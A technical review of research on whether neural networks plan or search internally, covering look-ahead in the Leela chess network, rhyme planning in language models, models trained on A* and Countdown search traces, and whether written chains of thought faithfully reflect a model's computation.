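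Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. In 60 percent of the puzzles tested, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. The network therefore seems to use information about what the piece could do from its future square, which is part of what a world model would supply.

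Finally, a probe given the landing square of the first move predicted the landing square of the third with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15 percent accurate on a network with random weights.

These results are good evidence of look-ahead, which means using a representation of later steps to choose the current one, but they come from a selected set of positions. In 83 percent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. They write that they did not test whether the network compares multiple lines, and they regard such comparison as a possible definition of search.

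A stored pattern could also explain part of the evidence. Suppose the network has learned that a certain knight sacrifice works when a rook can reach the h-file and the king can't escape. Recognizing this pattern requires information about h4, so patching h4 would hurt the network's output even if it never worked through the moves in order. The results with the piece-movement heads are some evidence against a pattern that covers the whole combination, because they suggest that the network assembles the combination from the moves of individual pieces.

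### Longer lines and rival moves

A search should be able to extend a line by repeating the same operation. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found some evidence for this in the same Leela network. Probes could predict the landing squares of the fifth and seventh moves, but their accuracy fell for moves further ahead. Accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still better than on a network with random weights.

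How much a later move mattered depended heavily on the type of position. Patching its landing square had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured on the square where the player's piece landed and the player then moved elsewhere, but little effect when the player recaptured. The head in layer 12 showed the same difference, which appeared whether the sequence came at the start of a line or later. The network therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at different depths, at least for some kinds of exchange.

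Cruz then studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, to which the network gave probabilities of about one half each. Patching the landing square of the third move in B's line often raised the probability of A, and vice versa. Information about two different lines of play can therefore influence the same decision.

This is the closest any of the Leela experiments comes to showing a comparison. But the network's probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering B's score raises A's probability, and every policy compares the scores of its moves in this sense. Explicit search would also require each score to come from an evaluation of where that line leads. A score could instead reflect a familiar pattern that happens to include the later square. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't determine whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

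In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined how a newer Leela network arrives at different candidate moves. They approximated its layers with simpler components, many of which respond to something a chess player can name, such as a square that a bishop attacks. They then switched components off one at a time to see which moves lost or gained probability. They call the components that matter for a move, together with the connections between them, its reasoning pathway. Across positions, the pathways for different candidate moves ran largely in parallel.

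In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for a pawn capture and 26.1 percent for another queen capture. The pathway for the checkmate included the white bishop on d3, which the mate relies on, and the squares that a black rook defends. Lin and colleagues attribute the split between these moves to too much weight on defensive concerns around White's pawn on g2.

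The network evidently processes information about several moves at once, as a search would also have to do. But this example concerns the merits of immediate moves, and doesn't show the network computing the different positions they lead to. An explicit search one move deep would apply each move and find that one of them ends the game. The network ranked a pawn capture above that move, even though the relevant information was present in the network.

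### Right moves that later layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of similar failures in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They used the logit lens, which sends an intermediate layer's activations straight to the output stage to show which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In a tournament between versions of the network stopped at different layers, the version stopped after 11 of the 15 layers had a rating of 1082, compared with 1670 after 14 layers and 2268 for the full network.

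Although the later layers improve play overall, they sometimes replace a correct move with a wrong one. Sandmann and colleagues call these cases "forgotten puzzles". Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6 percent end in checkmate.

In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still ranked first just before the last component of the last layer, which makes it less likely that it came first in one of the many layers by luck. Sandmann and colleagues also repeated the earlier tests for look-ahead on these positions. The square of the third move was again unusually important, the same attention weight mattered, and the future move could be decoded with probes. The effects of the interventions were somewhat smaller, but the pattern was the same,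 so a breakdown of look-ahead doesn't explain the wrong answers.

The more likely cause is a learned preference for safe play. In 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move is part of a line with a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent the network chose a quiet move instead. Its late layers give increasing weight to considerations such as king safety. When the researchers shifted the activations against these preferences, the network recovered the right move in 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. A shift toward aggressive play should recover some sacrifices whatever caused the original error, but the result does show that the network could still produce the right move in those cases.

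A mechanism can thus be active without deciding the output, because the network adds its contribution to others. Suppose a network is choosing between a sacrifice and a quiet move, and its other computations put the sacrifice 1 point behind in log odds. Look-ahead adds 2 points to the sacrifice, raising its probability to 73 percent. A late layer then subtracts 2 points for the danger to the king, and the probability falls to 27 percent. If a researcher removes look-ahead's contribution, the probability drops to about 5 percent. This is a large change, but the network plays the quiet move either way.

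For most positions this arrangement may work well, since giving up a piece usually loses. Sandmann and colleagues report that in forgotten puzzles the search used for training would put almost all its weight on the solution, so the error doesn't come from the answers the network learned to copy. In 97.0 percent of these puzzles, the network's own value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, so a program that compared the two estimates would have picked the correct move.

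## Planning ahead within a language model's forward pass

A language model produces one token per forward pass, and pretraining scores it only on how well it predicts the next token. It could still select a later word first, as people often do when they write rhymes, and then choose the words in between to lead up to it. The finished text doesn't show whether this happened, because a model that selects its rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line can also write a good couplet.

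Information about later words can help a model predict the next one. Suppose a sentence begins "Someone who handles financial records is", and the likely nouns are "accountant" with probability 0.6, "bookkeeper" with 0.3 and "auditor" with 0.1. The next word should then be "an" with probability 0.7 and "a" with 0.3. A model can get these probabilities right by representing the likely nouns before it writes the article, so ordinary training can produce some look-ahead unintentionally.

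Language models can also store such information. They compute separate activations for each token, and these stay fixed as the text grows. Later forward passes can read them through attention, so whatever the model computes at the end of one line of a poem is available when it generates each word of the next.

### Rabbit, habit and green

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for a plan of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that the model improvised, arriving at "rabbit" only at the last word because it rhymes with "grab it" and fits the subject of carrots.

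To examine the computation, the researchers trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates part of the model using components called features. The transcoder had 30 million features, most of them inactive on any given text, and a person can often name what a feature responds to. The researchers then traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". Important ones were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The end of "grab it" activated features for rhyming sounds, which activated features for words that would fit, including "rabbit" and "habit".

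Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words before it changed too. The "rabbit" features had helped produce the word "like", which introduced a comparison in the original line. Without them, the model dropped the comparison and wrote that the man's hunger was "a powerful habit". The researchers also suppressed the features for both candidate words and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

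Researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70 percent of the time. In some of the new lines, the earlier words lead naturally to the ending. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In others the ending is poorly prepared, as in the line about a chatbot "who tried to be helpful and green".

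The 70 percent figure measures how often the model ends the line with an inserted word, not how often it plans without intervention. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so injecting it overrode whatever the model would have done. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence because it removes something the model had computed itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed the others or the model doesn't always plan. They also caution that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are successes.

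### Two conditions for planning ahead

Before this experiment, most evidence for such plans came from probes that predict future words from a model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this evidence isn't enough to show planning. A probe could predict many future outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting in twos takes no planning. As with the Sokoban and chess networks, a successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects.

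Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that

1. causes the model to produce that word at least two tokens later (forward planning), and
2. causes the model to produce a context in which the word fits (backward planning).

The paper's example for the second condition is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the word "is" would come next whatever the capital was. The model meets the second condition only if its representation of "Austin" helps to produce "is". Otherwise, it has recalled a fact early without working toward it.

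They looked for both kinds of planning in five models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (0.6B to 14B). The simplest task used sentences like the one about financial records. All the models were good at writing "a" where it was needed, but "a" is also the more common article. The two smallest models never wrote "an". The 4B and 8B models sometimes wrote it, and the 14B model wrote it in more than 80 percent of the sentences that needed it.

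The smaller models can sometimes work out the later word but still choose the wrong word before it. In a similar task, a text says that there were five dogs and four went away, and the model has to continue "Now there". Models below 14B parameters could work out the answer but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and promoted other features that produce "an". Turning the noun features off made the model worse at writing "an". In sentences where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying the noun features by five often corrected the mistake, even in the 4B and 8B models. Sentences that needed "a" hardly changed, presumably because the models write "a" by default.

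Noun features such as "accountant" influence the choice of "a" or "an" largely through other features that select the article, rather than directly. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features while holding all other features fixed, the effects became much weaker. Still, the plan covers only two words, and the model has only two articles to choose between.

### Couplets in Qwen3

Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen gave the same models 985 first lines, and the 14B model completed about 60 percent of them with a proper rhyme. Its computation looked different from Haiku's, with little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Features that detect when the line is about to end made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

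The researchers then replaced the features for that sound with those of another couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40 percent of the time, which is moderate evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under the intervention, then had the model finish each line with the intervention still in place. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from both lines, though it should have done so more often from the new line if that line had prepared for the rhyme.

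This test may miss weak preparation. Because the new rhyme is still active, the model might be able to end almost any line on it, which would hide a modest advantage for the line written with that rhyme in place. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features in the larger models that promote a particular word shortly before it appears, such as "night" ahead of the phrase "in the night". When they activated such features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes produced words that led up to the promoted word. The models may therefore plan a phrase at a time, although the features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

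### The rhyme word or the line break

In *What's the Plan?* (January 2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues reached the more positive conclusion that all 23 open models they tested plan in this way. The models came from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families and had 1B to 32B parameters.

Their method needs no transcoder. They collected 85 first lines for each of ten rhyming sounds and averaged the activations at the end of the lines. To switch a poem from the sound of "pain" to the sound of "sick", for example, they added this to the activations at one token:

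1.5 × (average for lines rhyming with "sick" − average for lines rhyming with "pain")

This worked in nearly every model at the last word of the first line. The models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the original.

Maar and colleagues also tested backward planning, by a different method from Hanna and Ameisen's. They removed the last word of the second line and had the model complete the line without seeing the first. For example, they tested whether the model would complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick", although nothing in the text now called for a rhyme with "brick". In all 23 models, the completions had the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. For lines that the models had written under the intervention, the completions had the new rhyme at a similar rate.

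This test can detect weaker preparation, because the line has to suggest the rhyme by itself. But part of the effect could come from the poem's subject. Lines that end in "night", "light" or "bright" are often about light, so an average over such lines may reflect their topic as well as their sound. A second line about the moon would then tend to end in "light" even if the model had not chosen that word in advance.

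The intervention at the last word is also limited evidence of planning. A model that improvises can look back at the first line for the rhyme sound when it reaches the end of the second, so changing the stored sound would redirect its rhyme too. An effect at the line break is harder to explain by improvisation, because there is no rhyme word there and the model must have copied information to that position and then used it. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

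In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70B parameters. Their probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and this signal grew with model size in all three families. They then replaced the activations at one token with those from a poem that had a different rhyme. The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other poem's rhyme when all layers were patched at once.

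| Model | Rhyme word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Replacing the line break made no other model switch rhymes more than 7 percent of the time. Most models therefore hold information about the rhyme at the line break but barely use it, which is the situation Hanna and Ameisen warned about. In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads account for most of the copying from the rhyme word to the line break. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and they count rhymes without measuring whether the rest of the line led up to them.

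The best evidence in an open model that a stored rhyme affects the words before it comes from Gemma 2 9B, where Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that read the stored rhyme. In a poem about a brick house, changing the rhyme turned "enduring every trick" into "enduring sun and rain". Replacing just those two heads' activations with the ones they have under the new rhyme produced most of the shift toward the new phrase. The heads usually contribute near the end of the line, so the model seems to prepare for the rhyme a few words ahead.

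### Improvisation in smaller models

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B the carrot couplet, and it continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it met two requirements. It had to promote a later word, and suppressing it early had to remove that word from the text and change both the next word and a word in between. No feature met both requirements. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues for the sound combined with cues for compulsion, such as "had to grab". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Haiku.

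The same model did plan in some programming tasks. One task was to sort pairs by their second item, which has index 1 in Python. Before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature promoting the later "1" was active. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. On other tokens in similar tasks, the model improvised.

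In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat the line-break experiment with open tools on four models of 0.6B to 2.6B parameters. The injected word took effect immediately instead of at the end of the line. In one setup with Gemma 2 2B, it became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, and the rhyme did not change.

The choice of features could explain this failure. Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing back from the word "rabbit", whereas Jacopin selected features by the words they promote, which favours features that make the model write a word immediately. Jacopin therefore added a test without features, replacing all of Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break with those from a poem identical except for the last word before the break. The rhyme changed to match the other poem in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference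 that could easily be chance. Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" in these models and makes no claim about Haiku.

### How far scale and method explain the differences

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Word features at the line break | Injected word ends the line in 70% of cases |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Features that promote a later word | Improvisation |
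| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Average difference between rhymes, at one token | Rhyme word works broadly, line break mainly in two Gemma models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Rhyme features at the end of the first line | Forward planning, little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | All activations at one token | Line break matters only in Gemma 3 27B |
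| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Word features, then all activations, at the line break | Rhyme doesn't move |

Much of the conflict comes from looking for planning at different positions. Maar and colleagues count an effect at the rhyme word as planning, while Ma and Rui look for one at the line break. Their results largely agree for the models they both tested. Gemma 3 27B uses the line break, and Qwen3 32B relies on the rhyme word.

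Model size explains part of the remaining differences. The failures in the smallest models are compatible with planning in Haiku, and within Gemma 3 the effect at the line break appears in the 27B model but not the 12B. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 9B uses the line break and Llama 3.1 70B doesn't. Some difference in design or training must also matter, and none of the studies identifies it. The open models are also much weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so their limits are weak evidence about what those systems do.

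Another reason the results on backward planning differ is that Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a line makes its rhyme easier to reach while the rhyme is still active in the model, whereas Maar and colleagues tested whether the line suggests the rhyme on its own. A line that hints slightly at its ending could fail the first test and pass the second.

### Candidates without a comparison

Haiku looks ahead when it uses "rabbit" to choose "like", and so does Qwen3 when it uses "accountant" to choose "an". It is less clear that either model compares possible futures, as explicit search requires.

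The couplet comes closest to showing a comparison of possible futures, because "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break. But these are two possible last words, and a future here would be a whole line that ends in one of them. Both words fit the rhyme and "rabbit" also fits the carrot, so "rabbit" could become the stronger candidate before the model has represented any line that ends in it. The switch to "habit" doesn't show a comparison either, because a model that simply follows its strongest candidate would also choose the next one when the first is removed, as in the chess puzzles with two good moves.

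To show that the model compares candidates by their consequences, researchers would need to find a representation of how well a line ending in "rabbit" would turn out. They could then lower that estimate while leaving the features for the word, its sound and its link to carrots unchanged. If the model switched to "habit", that would show that its choice depends on the estimate. The couplet experiments changed the candidate words or the rhyme, neither of which isolates such an estimate.

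A behavioural version of this test would add an unusual requirement before the couplet begins, such as that no word in the second line may contain the letter K. This allows both "rabbit" and "habit" but rules out a comparison using "like". If the remaining ways of reaching "rabbit" are awkward, a model that worked out its lines in advance should lose some of its preference for the word at the line break, whereas a model that chose it by association would keep the preference and later have difficulty completing the line. The requirement would have to be rare in the training text, because the model might otherwise have learned a separate response to it.

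Most experiments so far would not distinguish a learned rhyming habit from a plan. Training text contains many couplets, and a model that predicts the rhyme early can predict the words leading up to it more accurately. Training could produce one mapping from a first line to likely rhymes, and another from a rhyme to the phrases that usually precede it. Such a model would meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions without comparing candidate lines. Its planning would be amortized in the broad sense. It could also be using a plan template, such as "his hunger was like a" followed by an adjective and an animal, and filling the last slot first.

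The evidence from open models fits this account better than it fits a general search procedure, which should work across tasks. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing articles and for writing couplets, and they describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions.

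Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the usual training method puts little pressure on models to develop more planning, because the model always continues from the correct text, even where it would have written something else. If it wrongly predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still receives "an" as input and can go on to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning on text that the model writes itself, an early wrong word stays in place and affects everything after it. They expect such training to create more pressure to plan ahead, but they didn't test this.

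## Written-out reasoning: search, imitated search or a remembered procedure

A chain of thought can have features of all three kinds of planning. A learned function produces every token, as in amortized planning. But the model can use its text to list several options, work out where each one leads, and return to an earlier option when one fails. The text would then record an explicit search and keep track of the options left to explore, as A*'s list of open states does. The model can also follow a stored procedure, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro moved every block to the table before building the goal arrangement.

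### One puzzle, three explanations

In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Suppose the player must use 2, 4 and 6 once each to reach 14. A model writes the three lines in the first column below and gives the correct answer, (4 × 2) + 6.

| Text | If the model searches | If it imitates search | If it recalls a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 4 = 24, then 24 − 2 = 22. Too high. | The result makes the model drop this option | Texts like this usually begin with a failed attempt | Padding before the method |
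| Go back. 6 + 4 = 10, then 10 + 2 = 12. Too low. | The same happens again | Another failure, which has no effect on the next line | More padding |
| Go back. 4 × 2 = 8, then 8 + 6 = 14. | This option reaches the target, so the model stops | The network favoured this answer before it wrote anything | "Multiply the two small numbers and add the large one", with the slots filled |

The text appears to meet all four conditions for explicit search. It uses arithmetic as the world model, lists three futures, compares each with the target, and gives the one that matches as the answer. But the last condition holds only if the failed attempts affected what the model wrote next, and a reader can't tell from the text whether they did.

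The three explanations make different predictions for other puzzles. With a target of 22, a model that searches would stop after the first line. A model that imitates search might write two failed attempts anyway, and one that has only the stored method would get the puzzle wrong.

### Training on records of search

The clearest cases are small models trained from scratch on the records of search programs, because every step in these records has an exact meaning.

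In _Beyond A\*_, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) wrote the steps of A\* search as tokens. In a maze, "create 0 1 c1 c2" adds the square at column 0, row 1 to the open list, with a cost so far of 1 and an estimated remaining cost of 2. "Close" marks a square as examined. The finished plan follows this record of the search. They trained search-augmented models on puzzles with both the record and the plan, and solution-only models on puzzles with the plan alone.

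With small training sets of mazes, even the smallest search-augmented model did better than a much larger solution-only model. The search-augmented models reproduced thousands of tokens of A*'s record without error on more than 90 percent of the test mazes.

The researchers then trained a Sokoban model to write shorter records. They sampled 32 answers to each training puzzle and kept the shortest one if it ended in an optimal plan and was shorter than the original record. They trained the model on these answers, repeated the process twice, and called the result Searchformer.

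| Model | Parameters | Sokoban puzzles solved | Solved with an optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution-only | 45M | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Search-augmented | 45M | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Searchformer, third round | 45M | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Solution-only | 757M | 96.5% | 92.2% |

The test had only 200 puzzles, so each percentage point is two puzzles and the last two rows are too close to rank. Writing out a search let a small model match a model about 17 times its size. But the small solution-only model solved 90 percent of the puzzles, so a correct Sokoban plan is weak evidence that a model needed the search it wrote.

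Searchformer's records were on average 26.8 percent shorter than A*'s. The model may have learned a better estimate of the remaining cost than the one used in training, which only added up distances between boxes and targets and ignored walls. A better estimate would also let A* examine fewer states. The model may also be skipping states that A* has to examine to be sure that no shorter plan exists. It would then usually find an optimal plan but couldn't guarantee it, which is consistent with its finding one 93.7 percent of the time.

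*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used training data from the number game Countdown that included failed searches. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a short search record in the same format, for reaching 10 using all of 2, 3 and 5. The search starts with 2 × 5 = 10, but the 3 is left over, and adding or subtracting it gives 13 or 7. The search then goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 11 or 1 with the remaining 5. It goes back again and tries 2 + 3 = 5, and 5 + 5 reaches the target.

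In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, each problem involved combining four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The first step has 24 options (6 pairs of numbers and 4 operations), the second has 12 and the third has 4, which gives at most 1,152 complete sequences of steps. Twelve simple search programs generated 500,000 search records, of which only 57 percent reached the target. A model with 250 million parameters trained on these records solved 51.3 percent of new problems. The same kind of model trained on 500,000 direct solutions, with no failed attempts, solved 25.7 percent.

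The model had to do the arithmetic itself because no outside program calculated the results of its operations. It made about two arithmetic errors per record. It didn't closely follow any one of the twelve programs. The largest overlap in the states visited was 0.57, with a depth-first search.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further. Three rounds of sampling answers and retraining on the correct ones added about 5 percentage points, and a reinforcement learning method that also took the length of the record into account added about 6. The improved models solved about 36 percent of a set of training problems on which the original search had failed, and about 4 percent of another set that none of the twelve programs could solve. The 4 percent is better evidence of new strategies, since another of the twelve programs might have solved some of the problems in the first set. Even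 so, the problems were hard only for programs that discarded options too early, since a program that tried all 1,152 lines would solve every solvable problem.

*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes a way to correct the model's own records. When the model fails to explore a step that leads to the solution, the method adds that step to the record, and the model continues from there.

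The Countdown model comes close to explicit search, because a problem counts as solved only if the search record itself reaches the target. Searchformer writes its plan after the search record, so it could produce the plan without using that record.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the plan depends on the record, or trace. They trained models of about 380 million parameters on 30-by-30 mazes with A* traces, and wrote a program that checks every step of a model's trace against the rules of A*.

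They also trained models on swapped traces, which pair each maze with its own correct plan but the A* record of a different maze. After this training, the models wrote only invalid traces, which searched the wrong maze and often passed through walls.

The table shows how often each model's plan was correct. "Wilson" and "corridor" mazes have no loops, and corridor mazes also have many long passages. "Caves" have open chambers. The last three rows come from a separate experiment with Qwen3 8B, a language model already trained on ordinary text.

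| Model and training mazes | Traces in training | Wilson | Corridor | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, Wilson | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| From scratch, Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| From scratch, Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| From scratch, random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% |
| From scratch, random walls | Swapped | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% |
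| Qwen3 8B, Wilson | None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, Wilson | Correct | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, Wilson | Swapped | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

In the models trained from scratch, a trace about the wrong maze helped as much as a correct one, and sometimes much more. In the random-wall models, the advantage of these swapped traces appeared again when the researchers repeated the training from different starting weights. The text contains no search of the maze being solved, so these models must find their plans in their activations, which makes them a clear example of imitated search.

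Why an irrelevant trace helps is less clear. Each extra token gives the network another forward pass in which to work on the maze, whatever the token means. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest, as a speculation, that a trace works like an addition A to the prompt T that makes a solution more likely:

P(the answer to T + A solves T) > P(the answer to T alone solves T)

This formula does not require A to make sense to a reader. Training on a mixture of correct and swapped traces also gave lower accuracy than training on either kind alone, which suggests that for these models, the consistency of the traces affects accuracy more than their correctness does.

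Valmeekam and colleagues describe the Qwen3 results as largely consistent with the rest, but in their table, swapped traces gave slightly lower accuracy than no traces on Wilson and corridor mazes and much lower accuracy on caves. On corridor mazes, correct traces raised accuracy from 78.2 to 99.3 percent, and every trace that came with a correct plan was valid. Qwen3 therefore seems to benefit from the trace's content, at least on mazes similar to its training data.

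The evidence from models trained from scratch on correct traces is mixed. On Wilson mazes, 97.7 percent of the Wilson-trained model's correct plans came with a fully valid trace, which is high given that a single wrong token can make a trace invalid. In a separate experiment on problems that needed longer searches than any in training, only 51.8 percent of correct plans did. Across all the test mazes, about 8 percent of the Wilson-trained model's answers contained a valid search but then gave a different plan from the one the search had found.

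The length of a trace was also a poor guide to the difficulty of the problem. The researchers gave the Wilson-trained model 100 grids with no walls, which A* solves with very little work. The model solved only 5 and often wrote until it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens.

### Rewarding only the answer

DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the program marks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Like the other well-known reasoning models, R1 was not trained mainly on records of A* searches.

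In GRPO, a common version of this method, the score of attempt i compares its reward r with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so a detour the model later abandoned gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. An attempt with a meaningless trace also gets full credit if its answer is correct.

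Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to their maze models. The share of random-wall mazes solved by the model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of its correct plans that had a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. The Wilson model trained on swapped traces reached 99.5 percent of Wilson mazes solved without ever writing a valid trace.

The reward still depends on whether a trace is useful. If checking a result makes a correct answer more likely, attempts that include the check will succeed more often, and training will reinforce checking. But a useful trace earns no extra reward if a reader can follow it.

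Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this training as moving the test half of "generate and test" into the model. This is amortization in the broad sense, because the trained model directly produces the kind of text that previously passed the check.

A program can also run a search over a language model's outputs. In Tree of Thoughts, the best-known such method, the model proposes and rates next steps, while ordinary code keeps the list of options and chooses which to explore next. The whole system performs explicit search, regardless of what happens inside the model. The code can't drop an option or return to a dead end by mistake, but the search still depends on the model's proposals and ratings. Gandhi and colleagues object that such methods require many runs of the model and usually don't improve it.

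AlphaZero trains on the results of such a search in chess, but doing the same with a language model is harder. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, compared with about thirty legal moves in a chess position. The search also needs a value estimate for unfinished text, and it's often hard to tell whether a partial argument will succeed.

### Can readers trust the text?

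Kambhampati and colleagues argue that people should stop treating the text a model writes before its answer as a record of reasoning. One example they dispute is the "aha moment", a passage in which R1 seemed to realize something halfway through a problem. A person who says "aha" is reporting a change that has already happened in their mind. A language model's next forward pass differs from the last only in having one more token of input, so they see no reason to think R1's "aha" reports anything.

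Kambhampati and colleagues add that the traces that help a model most may be the least useful to readers. An early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its traces. They report that DeepSeek retrained it on readable English examples and that its accuracy fell. In a study, they also found that showing people a model's trace made them more likely to accept its answer, even when the answer was wrong.

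The point about "aha" proves less than it seems to. Adding a single state to A*'s open list can change every later step of the search. Similarly, a token such as "wait" could lead a model to check its work, whether or not the word reflects a realization. To test this, researchers would have to remove the word and see whether the rest of the text changes.

The swapped traces show that a trace can help without being true. Models may still use true traces, and Qwen3's results on corridor mazes are evidence that some do. A model also can't solve a long enough problem in a single forward pass, so it has to store some intermediate results in its text, though possibly in a form that readers can't understand.

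Kambhampati and colleagues accept part of this. They write that a trace can have a readable meaning but doesn't have to, and they don't criticize research on how traces help the model. They object to relying on the text when nobody has verified it. Many studies sort passages into types such as "reflection" or "backtracking", and they consider these studies too qualitative to connect the text to the answer.

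### How thoroughly models explore

Even a model that uses its text to search may search badly. In the invented Countdown trace above, the model multiplies 6 by 4 to get 24, tries subtracting 2, and moves on without trying 24 ÷ 2. A systematic search would have tried every operation before going back.

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) reports that several leading models of the time took invalid steps, explored the same options again, and drew conclusions that their own text didn't support. They did well on simple problems, but their performance dropped sharply as the problems became more complex. You would expect this drop from a model that explores unsystematically, because it can miss the right option at any step. If it does so one time in ten at each step, it has an 81 percent chance of finding a two-step solution, but only a 35 percent chance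 of finding one with ten steps.

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested exploration with the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3-by-3 frame until they are in order. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable arrangements, none needing more than 31 moves, so A* solves it easily. They gave four models 50 puzzles to solve without running code.

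OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 8 percent of the puzzles from the rules alone, 22 percent after seeing worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and 30 percent after seeing the same examples worked out by a simple search. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle from the rules alone and none with the examples. Its most common error was an invalid move, such as sliding a tile that wasn't next to the gap, which means it had lost track of the board.

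The models did better when the researchers let them continue from the last valid board after each failure, up to three times. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose to 68 percent when it was also given a description of the error and the length of the shortest solution. On the puzzles it solved, it took an average of 24 minutes and used 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, while the shortest solutions averaged 21 moves. Gemini reached 18 percent without any description of its errors, so the outside program's tracking of the board may explain much of the gain.

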